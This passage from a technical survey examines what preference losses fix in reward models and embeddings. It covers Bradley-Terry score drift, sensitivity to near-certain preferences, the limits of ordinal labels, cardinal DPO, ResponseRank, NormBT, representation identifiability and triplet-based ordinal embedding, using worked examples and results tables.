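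The proof requires data that can include all three comparisons among three answers, over a wide range of gaps. It also requires the same link for all prompts. If labellers are careless about poems and careful about medicine, the same frequency corresponds to different gaps in the two subjects.

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain one verdict per pair, so there is no rate of agreement among labellers to convert into a gap between the two answers' scores. The standard loss treats the single verdict as if 100% of labellers had agreed with it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that only an infinite gap can reach that 100% target.

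Statisticians call a dataset separable if some setting of the model ranks every pair correctly. Unbeaten answers have no finite best score, and on separable data the whole network has the same problem, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every gap between preferred and rejected scores and lowers the loss. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its number of caveats by a single weight, and the preferred answer in every training pair contains exactly one more caveat than the rejected one. The gap then equals the weight. Gradient descent in small steps brings the weight to 2.2 after a certain amount of training, to 4.6 after ten times as much and to 6.9 after a hundred times as much. The probability the model assigns to each training label rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, although the labels never change.

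Regularisation stops the growth at a point the developer chooses. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared weight, the gap settles at 1.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$, which correspond to probabilities of 84% and 97%. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), the constant $\beta$ in DPO only slows the drift and does not change where it ends.

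The relative sizes of the gaps are also unreliable. In the same example, a new pair whose answers differ by three caveats gets a gap three times as large, but labellers may think the second and third caveats add almost nothing. Single verdicts in favour of the more cautious answer would look the same either way.

As one remedy, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* lowers the loss's target from 100% when a rating shows that the labeller only slightly preferred an answer. With a target of 60%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and rises if the gap widens further. The method requires ratings of preference strength and a rule for converting "slightly better" into a percentage.

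### Preferences close to certainty

Collecting many verdicts on each pair removes the drift, but large gaps remain hard to measure. If 99% of labellers prefer an answer, a sample of 100 labellers is unanimous 37% of the time. If 99.9% prefer it, the sample is unanimous 90% of the time. These preference rates correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, so a unanimous sample is only weak evidence for one gap over the other.

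Errors of this size spread to other pairs. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 1% of the time, so that both A and C are much better than B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up to $4.60 - 4.60 = 0$, and A beats C 50% of the time. Now raise the first figure to 99.9%. The sum becomes $6.91 - 4.60 = 2.31$, and A beats C about 91% of the time. A change of less than one percentage point in a preference that was already nearly certain has moved another by 41 points. (Under the normal link, the same change moves it to 78%.)

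Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this happens with any smooth, symmetric link whose probabilities approach 0 and 1. For the Bradley-Terry model the rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

At the example's starting point, the rate is $0.25/0.0099$, or about 25. The denominator shrinks towards zero as the first preference approaches certainty, so the rate has no upper limit.

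Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference on that missing pair jumped from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps came where the formula does not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment supports the general worry about sensitivity to small changes more than it supports the exact formula.

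They describe a trade-off for developers, who can either represent near-certain preferences faithfully and accept unstable predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences. They also prove that rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect. Comparing A with C directly would also help if someone knows that this pair will matter.

### What the order alone cannot decide

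Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal data can always choose the best feasible model. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B is better by 0.2 units on each of two trivial prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is far more valuable.

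Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model gives the better answer on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their labels are identical, but they disagree about which prompt matters more and therefore prefer different models. Any method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, so its choice is wrong for one of them.

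The theorem assumes a trade-off between prompts. If one feasible model gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are common in practice, and they tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A trade-off could explain this result, but so could overfitting or mistaken labels.

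They also assume that the developer has one consistent set of preferences over whole models, under which a model's value is a sum over prompts. The proof does not involve disagreement between people.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give a stronger result about how bad the choice can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for each query. They assume there are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so the same strategy has to be used for many queries. The table gives invented values for an example like theirs, with three queries that the model cannot distinguish.

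| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best choice, but it comes second on every query. Standard training on comparisons amounts here to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for first place and one for second. A receives 4 points, C 3 and B 2, so A wins. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, every comparison would have the same result, but C would be the worst of the three.

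Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some set of values, any method choosing among $m$ strategies will pick one that is worse than the best by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Because this is a worst case, it is little help in estimating how often training goes wrong. They suggest backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its own reasoning, as a practical example. For each of 50 problems, they paired a correct answer that backtracks with a correct one that does not. A language model acting as the labeller chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases, although backtracking helps on harder problems.

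### Does disagreement measure importance?

Both impossibility proofs assume that verdicts reveal only the order of the answers. Noisy verdicts also carry information about how much better one answer is, as the results of Skalse and colleagues on comparisons of fragments show, and a Bradley-Terry model uses this information. If labellers split 60 to 40 on the trivial prompts and 99 to 1 on the medical one, the fitted gap is about 11 times as large for the medical prompt, and training can give it priority. But the fitted gaps reflect what is at stake only if labellers agree more when the stakes are higher.

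Whitfill and Slocum give a case where comparisons do not reveal how much better one answer is. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one corrects an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health advice and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same gap. Choice frequencies measure how easily people can see a difference, and an obvious difference may be trivial. Changing the link function does not fix this, because any link that applies to all prompts turns equal frequencies into equal gaps.

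Zhao and colleagues add that nobody can check the assumed relation between noise and strength from the verdicts alone, and that some plausible relations are of little use. One such relation takes an answer's value to be its strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, rather than the logarithm of that strength. An answer with value 0.9 then beats one with value 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, but an answer with value 0.09 beats one with value 0.01 just as often, although the difference is ten times smaller. Comparisons within a prompt therefore determine only the ratios between values and leave each prompt's scale undetermined. Under this model the guaranteed loss grows even faster, in proportion to $m$ rather than to its square root.

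### Asking labellers for the strength

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask how much a labeller would pay to receive the better answer instead of the worse one. If $v$ is that amount, they train the reward model to reproduce it:

$$L = \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - v\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the gap equals $v$, so gaps do not drift towards infinity. A version for DPO replaces the rewards with log-probability ratios. Given enough such data, this method always finds the best feasible model if the amounts are accurate and five dollars are worth five times as much to the labeller as one dollar.

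Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements in total, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than making a plain choice. Nobody paid the amounts they named, and on a small set of shared examples the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time.

The experiment closest to the theorem used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts. Labellers judged each prompt and then chose between the models as a whole. Cardinal DPO picked a model the labeller considered at least as good in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (Ties count as correct for both.)

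A second experiment replaced the labellers with a reward model and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Cardinal DPO reached a mean reward 50% higher than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the cardinal labels had none of the errors that human labels would have.

The third experiment used the human amounts in full training:

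| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got no more comparisons right overall, but it did better on higher-stakes comparisons and worse on style, as one would expect if it allocates limited capacity differently. The gains are modest and depend on the settings. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6%.

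Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts refute the Bradley-Terry model, because the distribution of amounts over the dataset is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in the verdicts on any given pair, but allows the true gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

Graded labels can do harm if the grades are mostly noise. Xu and colleagues prove that a simple method that counts wins can recover the correct ranking faster when graded comparisons are reduced to which item won. But in their model, once we know which item won, the size of the grade is independent of the true gap between the items. "Strongly prefer" then carries no more information than "slightly prefer", so discarding the grade removes only noise. The result does not establish how reliable real grades are.

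### Strength without numbers

Models learn something about the strength of preferences from ordinary training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: the loss favours accurate probabilities, one scoring function has to fit all the comparisons, and neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar answers. With a single scoring function, for instance, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the gap between A and D has to be larger than any gap between neighbours, so comparisons that record only which answer won still limit the sizes of the gaps.

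They measured this in simulations with known true values, using the correlation between the sizes of the true gaps and the sizes of the learned ones. The correlation is 0 if a model has learned nothing about strength and 1 if it has learned the gaps perfectly up to scale. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored about 0.5, even when the simulated labellers never made mistakes. In that case, noise could not have revealed the sizes of the gaps, so the information must have come from how the network generalised. The true values in these simulations came from a randomly generated neural network, which another network is well suited to imitate, and human values may be harder to imitate.

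ResponseRank, their own method, adds a rough signal of strength, such as the time a labeller took to decide. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others at everything. The method therefore sorts comparisons into groups within which the signal is comparable, such as all those by one labeller, and uses only the order of the signal within each group. Suppose one labeller decided three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the score gaps in favour of the chosen answers. Training maximises the probability of the ranking from fastest to slowest,

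$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+e^{\Delta_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+e^{\Delta_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_3}}{e^{\Delta_3}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from an artificial last item with a gap of zero, which pushes the other gaps to be positive. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability. The method constrains the order of the gaps but not their scale, since multiplying three correctly ordered positive gaps by a large number brings $P$ closer to 1.

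In the simulations, ResponseRank improved both the learned strengths and the accuracy on new comparisons:

| Simulated labellers | Strength correlation, Bradley-Terry | Strength correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Psychological model of decision times | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

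Results on real data were more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements per comparison, and tested the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response times did not help, possibly because they included the time labellers spent filling in ratings and reasons. Labellers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four labellers helped most, adding 3.0 points and matching the ordinary method's result with about 30% fewer pairs.

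Some of the benefit had nothing to do with preference strength. On MultiPref's test set, even training with random rankings did better than three passes of ordinary training, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Random rankings had no such advantage on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement there probably reflects real information.

Datasets with one label per pair lack choice frequencies. Agreement among four labellers gives a coarse estimate of them, so it has the same weakness. Four labellers would probably be unanimous about both the corrected spelling mistake and the dangerous health advice, and ResponseRank would have no basis for ranking the second difference above the first.

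## How much of a reward model's internal representation does the loss fix?

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two open reward models that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, represents an answer as a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on this list only through the score that the last layer computes from it, so very different representations can fit the same comparisons.

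### Changes that leave the scores the same

Let $h_+$ and $h_-$ be the representations of the preferred and the rejected answer. The score is $r = w^\top h + b$, and since $b$ cancels, the difference that enters the loss is

$$\Delta = w^\top (h_+ - h_-).$$

Suppose the representation has two entries, with $h_+ = (2, 4)$, $h_- = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$. The difference between the representations is $(1, 3)$, so $\Delta = 1$ and the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning.

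Two kinds of change leave $\Delta$ as it is, and both follow from the formula in one line. We can multiply every representation by an invertible matrix $A$ and undo the change in the weights, with $h' = Ah$ and $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$:

$$w'^\top h' = w^\top A^{-1} A\, h = w^\top h.$$

For example, the matrix can double the first entry of every representation, and halving that entry's weight in $w$ keeps the reward the same. The matrix can also mix entries, for instance by replacing two features with their sum and difference. A single weight in $w$ therefore has no meaning by itself.

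We can also add to each representation a vector $v(x,y)$ at right angles to $w$, which means that $w^\top v(x,y) = 0$:

$$w^\top\big(h + v(x,y)\big) = w^\top h.$$

The added vector can vary from answer to answer in any way. In the example, the second entries, 4 and 1, have a weight of zero, so the scores would be the same if both entries were 0 or if they encoded whether the answer is in French.

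The score determines only the part of a representation along $w$, which is a single number. In Skywork's case, the loss leaves the other 4,095 dimensions, those at right angles to $w$, free. The prompt offset is also free, so adding the same vector to the representations of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Two reward models could therefore give the same scores even if one represents only the score and the other also represents the answer's full content. Both would pick the same answer in best-of-N sampling and give a policy the same rewards in training.

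Real networks have less freedom than the formula allows. A given architecture may not be able to produce some of these changes exactly, and training starts from a pretrained network whose representation already has a definite structure.

### When the network is frozen

Some developers freeze the network and train only $w$, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes. The design uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each one matches a recognisable concept. The developers train the autoencoder on general text, freeze it, and then train one weight per feature on comparisons, which lets them trace each score back to particular features.

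A frozen representation rules out the changes described above, but $w$ itself may still not be unique. Let $z_i = h_+ - h_-$ be the difference vector of training pair $i$. If a vector $u$ is at right angles to every $z_i$, then $(w+u)^\top z_i = w^\top z_i$, so $w$ and $w+u$ make the same predictions on all the training pairs. Conversely, if $w$ and $w'$ make the same predictions on these pairs, then $(w - w')^\top z_i = 0$ for every pair, so they differ only by such a vector. Even with unlimited verdicts on each pair, the loss fixes only the component of $w$ in the span of the difference vectors, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them.

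For example, suppose the frozen features measure how helpful, polite and honest an answer is, and the two answers in a training pair never differ in honesty. All the difference vectors have a zero in third place, and the third weight is free:

| Weights for helpful, polite, honest | Pair that differs by 1 in helpfulness | Pair that differs by 1 in politeness | New pair: 1 more honest, 1 less helpful |
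|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 88% | 73% | 12% |
| 2, 1, 5 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| 2, 1, −5 | 88% | 73% | 0.1% |

The percentages are the predicted chances that the more helpful, more polite or more honest answer wins. The three reward models agree on all the training data but disagree about whether honesty is worth a loss of helpfulness. Comparing answers that differ in honesty would settle the third weight, even if the answers also differed in helpfulness, as long as the two features did not always vary together.

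Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the estimated weights $\hat w$ approach the true ones when the features are fixed. They measure the error by

$$\|\hat w - w\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w)^\top z_i\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared error in the predicted gaps on the $n$ training pairs. With high probability, its square root shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{M/n}$ for a representation with $M$ entries. By this measure, the weights 2, 1, 5 and 2, 1, 0 in the example are zero distance apart, so the theorem gives no guarantee about honesty. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) avoids the difficulty by assuming that the covariance matrix of the difference vectors is positive definite, which means that the training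 pairs differ in every direction.

Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons, there is a problem in which choosing the answer that such a reward model scores highest earns at least 0.1 less true reward, on average, than the best choice. A pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of kinds of answers that are rare in the data, comes close to the best choice if the data cover the good answers well enough. In the example, this method would give an answer little credit for honesty, because the data do not rule out a weight of −5 for honesty.

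They hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis, and note that OpenAI trained them further for InstructGPT. When training updates the network along with $w$, the difference vectors change, so their initial span no longer limits what the score can come to depend on.

### How a comparison changes the network

A training step moves each quantity against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $\delta = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ be the prediction error, which is near 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round and near 0 when it confidently ranks it correctly. Differentiating $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ gives

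$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_+} = -\delta\, w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_-} = \delta\, w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\delta\,(h_+ - h_-).$$

The loss pushes the two answers' representations only along $w$, with equal strength and in opposite directions: the preferred answer's toward $+w$ and the rejected answer's toward $-w$. But training can only change the network's parameters, which all answers share, so a step usually also moves the representations of other answers, and in directions other than $\pm w$.

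The weights $w$ move along the whole difference between the two representations, including the parts that had no effect on the score. In the two-entry example, the error is 0.27 and the difference is $(1, 3)$. A step of size 0.1 changes $w$ from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1.03, 0.08)$. The second feature now affects the score, and its weight grew three times as much as the first feature's, only because the two answers differed three times as much in it.

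If the network is frozen, the preference loss never changes $w$ in a direction in which the training pairs do not differ. In the earlier example, the weight for honesty would stay at its random starting value unless the developer added a penalty on large weights, which would shrink it towards zero.

The same step changes the score of any other answer with representation $h$ by $\eta\,\delta\,h^\top(h_+ - h_-)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and we count only the effect of changing $w$. An answer's score rises if its representation has a positive inner product with $h_+ - h_-$, whatever words it uses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that reward models with a linear last layer generalise mainly through their hidden representations. They prove that, in some settings, such a model correctly ranks answers made of tokens absent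 from training if the representations are well structured. So the parts of the representation that the loss doesn't fix can still determine how a training preference generalises to new answers.

### Pairs that are close together

The size of the update to $w$ is $\delta\,\|h_+ - h_-\|$, the prediction error times the distance between the two representations. Suppose the model scores the two responses equally in each of two pairs, so the prediction error $\delta$ is 0.5 for both pairs. If the representations are 10 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other, the updates have lengths 5 and 0.5.

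Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that the distance between the two answers' representations distorts what reward models learn. In one of their examples, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies, and their representations are far apart. In another, the answers are two pieces of code that are nearly identical except for a logical error in one. Their representations are close, so the loss gives a weak signal where the model most needs correction.

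For the last layer, the relation is exact. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit on the update, which is proportional to the distance and assumes that the network responds smoothly to its parameters. A small distance therefore guarantees a small update, but the update can also be small when the distance is large. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled comparisons, they found that gradients grew steadily with distance among pairs with almost the same prediction error. The reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

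Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_+ - h_-\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts double. They trained two small models on 80,000 comparisons from each of two datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

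| Base model | Training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The gains are largest in reasoning, as the analysis predicts, and most of the test pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly had close representations. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories. For the Llama model trained on Skywork data, it fell from 89.9% to 88.8% on safety and from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat. The average rose on harder benchmarks, from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2 but only from 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. The running average was essential, since without it accuracy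 on reasoning with Gemma and Unified-Feedback fell to 65.0%, well below the standard loss.

NormBT removes only part of the imbalance. Under the standard loss, a step in $w$ changes a pair's own score gap by $\eta\,\delta\,\|h_+ - h_-\|^2$. For the same $\delta$, a pair at distance 10 therefore has its gap changed 100 times as much as a pair at distance 1, and NormBT reduces that ratio to 10. The method also assumes that close pairs are hard and correctly labelled. If two answers are close because they are about equally good, the label may be mostly noise, and NormBT gives that noise more weight.

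The distance bias also shows that a change that leaves the loss the same can still affect training. Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves all scores and losses unchanged. But the next update to $w$ is 10 times as large, and it changes the score gaps 100 times as much. Two reward models that score every comparison identically can therefore diverge if the same training continues.

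### Models with many outputs

Other kinds of network learn representations that their training data determine much more tightly. A language model has one output vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, and computes the probability of the next token from the representation $f(x)$ of the preceding text:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under one condition, two models of this form with the same probabilities have the same representation up to an invertible linear map. The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $A$ and $B$. The denominators cancel, and since both models give the same ratio,

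$$\big(g'(A) - g'(B)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(A) - g(B)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If the representations have $M$ entries, we need $M$ such equations, from $M$ pairs of tokens. Let the difference vectors of the output vectors form the columns of the matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x).$$

The matrix in front of $f(x)$ is the same for every text $x$, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. The matrices are invertible if none of the $M$ difference vectors is a linear combination of the others, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least $M+1$ possible outputs. Language models easily have that many, since they have tens of thousands of tokens and their representations have only a few thousand entries. In an experiment with two small word-embedding models,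 the learned representations looked different but nearly coincided after a linear map.

A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot meet the condition unless its representation has only one dimension. We can treat the model as a classifier whose input is a pair of answers, with $z = h_+ - h_-$ as the representation. It has two outputs, "the first answer wins" with output vector $w$ and "the second answer wins" with output vector zero. The only difference between the output vectors is $w$, and one vector cannot span thousands of dimensions. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this, because the classifier still has only two outputs.

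*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows what remains identifiable when the diversity condition fails. Only some dimensions of the representation contribute to the products $f(x)^\top g(y)$, and their number is the model's effective complexity. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when a linear map relates their representations within the contributing dimensions. The rest of the representation "can be arbitrarily distorted". For a single reward score, the effective complexity is one, which agrees with the direct derivation.

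They use this result to ask which regularities in a representation every equivalent model must share. For example, a linear classifier might predict from a text's representation how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" if it were appended to the text. If this regularity lies within the contributing dimensions, either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. A regularity that involves the other dimensions may appear in one model but not in an equivalent one. In a reward model, this second group includes regularities about everything in an answer except its score.

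Training a reward model on more outputs would fix more of its representation. ArmoRM, the other reward model Nadaf examined, predicts ratings on 19 objectives from one representation. Labels for all 19 can fix up to 19 dimensions, which still leaves thousands free.

The theorems describe which representations are compatible with the data, not which ones training usually produces. Marconato and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that parallelism within the contributing dimensions is preserved, but they point out that researchers regularly find parallel directions for related word pairs across a language model's whole representation. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm keeps distortions in the other dimensions small. Reward models trained from the same pretrained network may likewise resemble each other more than the loss requires.

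### What probes find in reward models

Researchers test what information a representation contains by training a probe, a small classifier, on the frozen network's activations. *Probing Preference Representations* used a single linear layer for each probe to test whether reward models represent an answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one probe per quality. The paper trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and tested it on about 1,000 new ones.

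Results for harmlessness varied widely. The probe was right 83.2% of the time on the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM, compared with 77.1% on a baseline, the general assistant LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. But it was right only 54.5% of the time on the reward model RM-Gemma-2B, compared with 68.7% on the baseline Gemma-2-2B. This variation is compatible with the geometry, since the loss doesn't determine whether a network keeps such information in a form that a linear probe can read. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities.

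Some of the higher scores are less informative than they look. Probes on five reward models all scored 90.9% on complexity, and probes on RM-Gemma-2B and the larger RM-Mistral-7B both scored 74.5% on correctness. These matches suggest that the probes often just predicted the most common label.

The benchmark's developers also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the correlation between the probe's accuracy on the reward model and the policy's performance was above 0.8. The reward models were trained from two base models on five amounts of preference data, so more data or a better base model could have improved both accuracy and performance, even if the reward score didn't depend on the information the probe detected.

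One proposed way to find out which qualities a score relies on is to measure how close an answer's representation is to the typical representation of, say, harmful or verbose answers. A problem with this interpretation is that moving a representation at right angles to $w$ changes these distances but not the score. The distances may still help identify unreliable rewards. When the method's developers ignored rewards for answers far from all the typical representations, the trained policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while ignoring the same number of rewards at random gave 54.3%.

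### Present but without effect

A reward model can represent a property without rewarding it. For example, if we add an entry to the representation that is 1 for honest answers and 0 for dishonest ones, and give it a weight of zero in $w$, a probe would detect honesty perfectly, but the entry would have no effect on the score.

Something close to this happens in practice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, froze the network of an existing reward model, Gemma-2B-RM, and trained a new $w$ on a large set of comparisons. They also computed the directions in which the difference vectors varied most, all at right angles to each other, and tested each of the top 100 as if it were $w$. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each ranked correctly:

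| Quality in the test comparisons | Trained $w$ | Best of 100 other directions |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The trained weights ranked answers by user-friendliness no better than chance, although the same representation contained the information needed to rank them better. Choosing the best of 100 directions on the test data inflates the accuracies in the right-hand column, since each category had only a little over 80 comparisons. But the best of 100 directions unrelated to the quality would reach only about 64% by chance. With a larger reward model, Llama3-8B-RM, the trained weights reached 71.9% on user-friendliness and the best direction reached 89.9%.

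Nadaf measured directly how much six concepts, such as agreement, verbosity and hedging, affect the score. Nadaf used contrasting examples to find a direction in the representation for each concept, then compared it with $w$. The cosine between the two is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Skywork model the six cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.34. This is far above the roughly 0.02 expected for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but most of each concept's direction still lies at right angles to $w$. In ArmoRM no cosine exceeded 0.08, but that model has 19 objectives and no single $w$, so the comparison used their average.

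Adding a concept's direction to Skywork's activations raised the score linearly. A linear last layer makes the score change linearly for any direction added just before it, so this result is doubtful evidence that the model represents the concept linearly, though Nadaf takes it as a strong sign. The slopes were about 2.9 times the cosines for all six concepts, as the formula predicts when the directions have equal length. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raised the score, so the extracted directions may share something other than the concepts they are named after.

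A large contribution along $w$ does not show what a score depends on either. The representation is a sum of contributions from all the layers, so multiplying each by $w$ gives its share of the score. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the largest shares came from the last three layers, with 5.6 points from the final one. Nadaf then replaced each layer's activations with those from the other answer and recomputed the score. The first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points, and the late layers had almost none. Across six such tests, each on a single pair, the two measures never agreed well.

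*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in two ordinary language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The internal features that produce a probe's output for a concept barely overlap with those that produce the model's text.

Distinctions that a reward model's score ignores can matter when someone reuses its representation. Luo and colleagues adapt a reward model to a new user by collecting a few of that user's comparisons and giving more weight to the directions in the representation that predict those comparisons well. The network does not change, but a quality such as humour, which had little influence on the original score, can largely determine the new one.

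## What do contrastive and triplet losses fix in an embedding?

A reward model uses its representation only to compute a score, but in an embedding the distances are the output. Search systems rank passages by their distance from a query, and researchers have proposed grouping participants in a public debate by the distance between their opinions. The losses that train embeddings compare distances or similarities, and how much they fix depends on which items are compared.

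### Ordering distances

A triplet records that item $i$ is closer to item $j$ than to item $k$:

$$\|x_i - x_j\| < \|x_i - x_k\|.$$

Triplet comparisons stay the same if we rotate, reflect or shift the whole set of points, or multiply all distances by the same positive number. Any combination of these changes is a similarity transformation, $x \mapsto \lambda R x + b$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proves that if the points densely fill a bounded, connected, open region, two layouts that agree on every triplet differ only by a similarity transformation.

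Triplets fix much more than an order of scores can, because they compare the gaps between points and not just their positions. Suppose points lie at every hundredth between 0 and 1. The point at 0.49 is closer to 0 than to 1, and the point at 0.51 is closer to 1. In any other layout with the same triplets and end points, the first must therefore lie below 0.5 and the second above it. The same argument then locates the points near one quarter and three quarters, a little less exactly, and so on for smaller intervals.

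Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, turn this argument into a bound. If every place between 0 and 1 is within $\alpha$ of some point, the triplets fix each point to within

$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \tfrac{3}{2}\right).$$

With about 500 evenly spaced points, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the bound is 0.023. Some slack typically remains with any finite number of points, because moving one point by a small enough amount changes no triplet. Five hundred points form about 62 million triplets, but Arias-Castro also proves that far fewer well-chosen triplets are enough in the limit, and that their number has to grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

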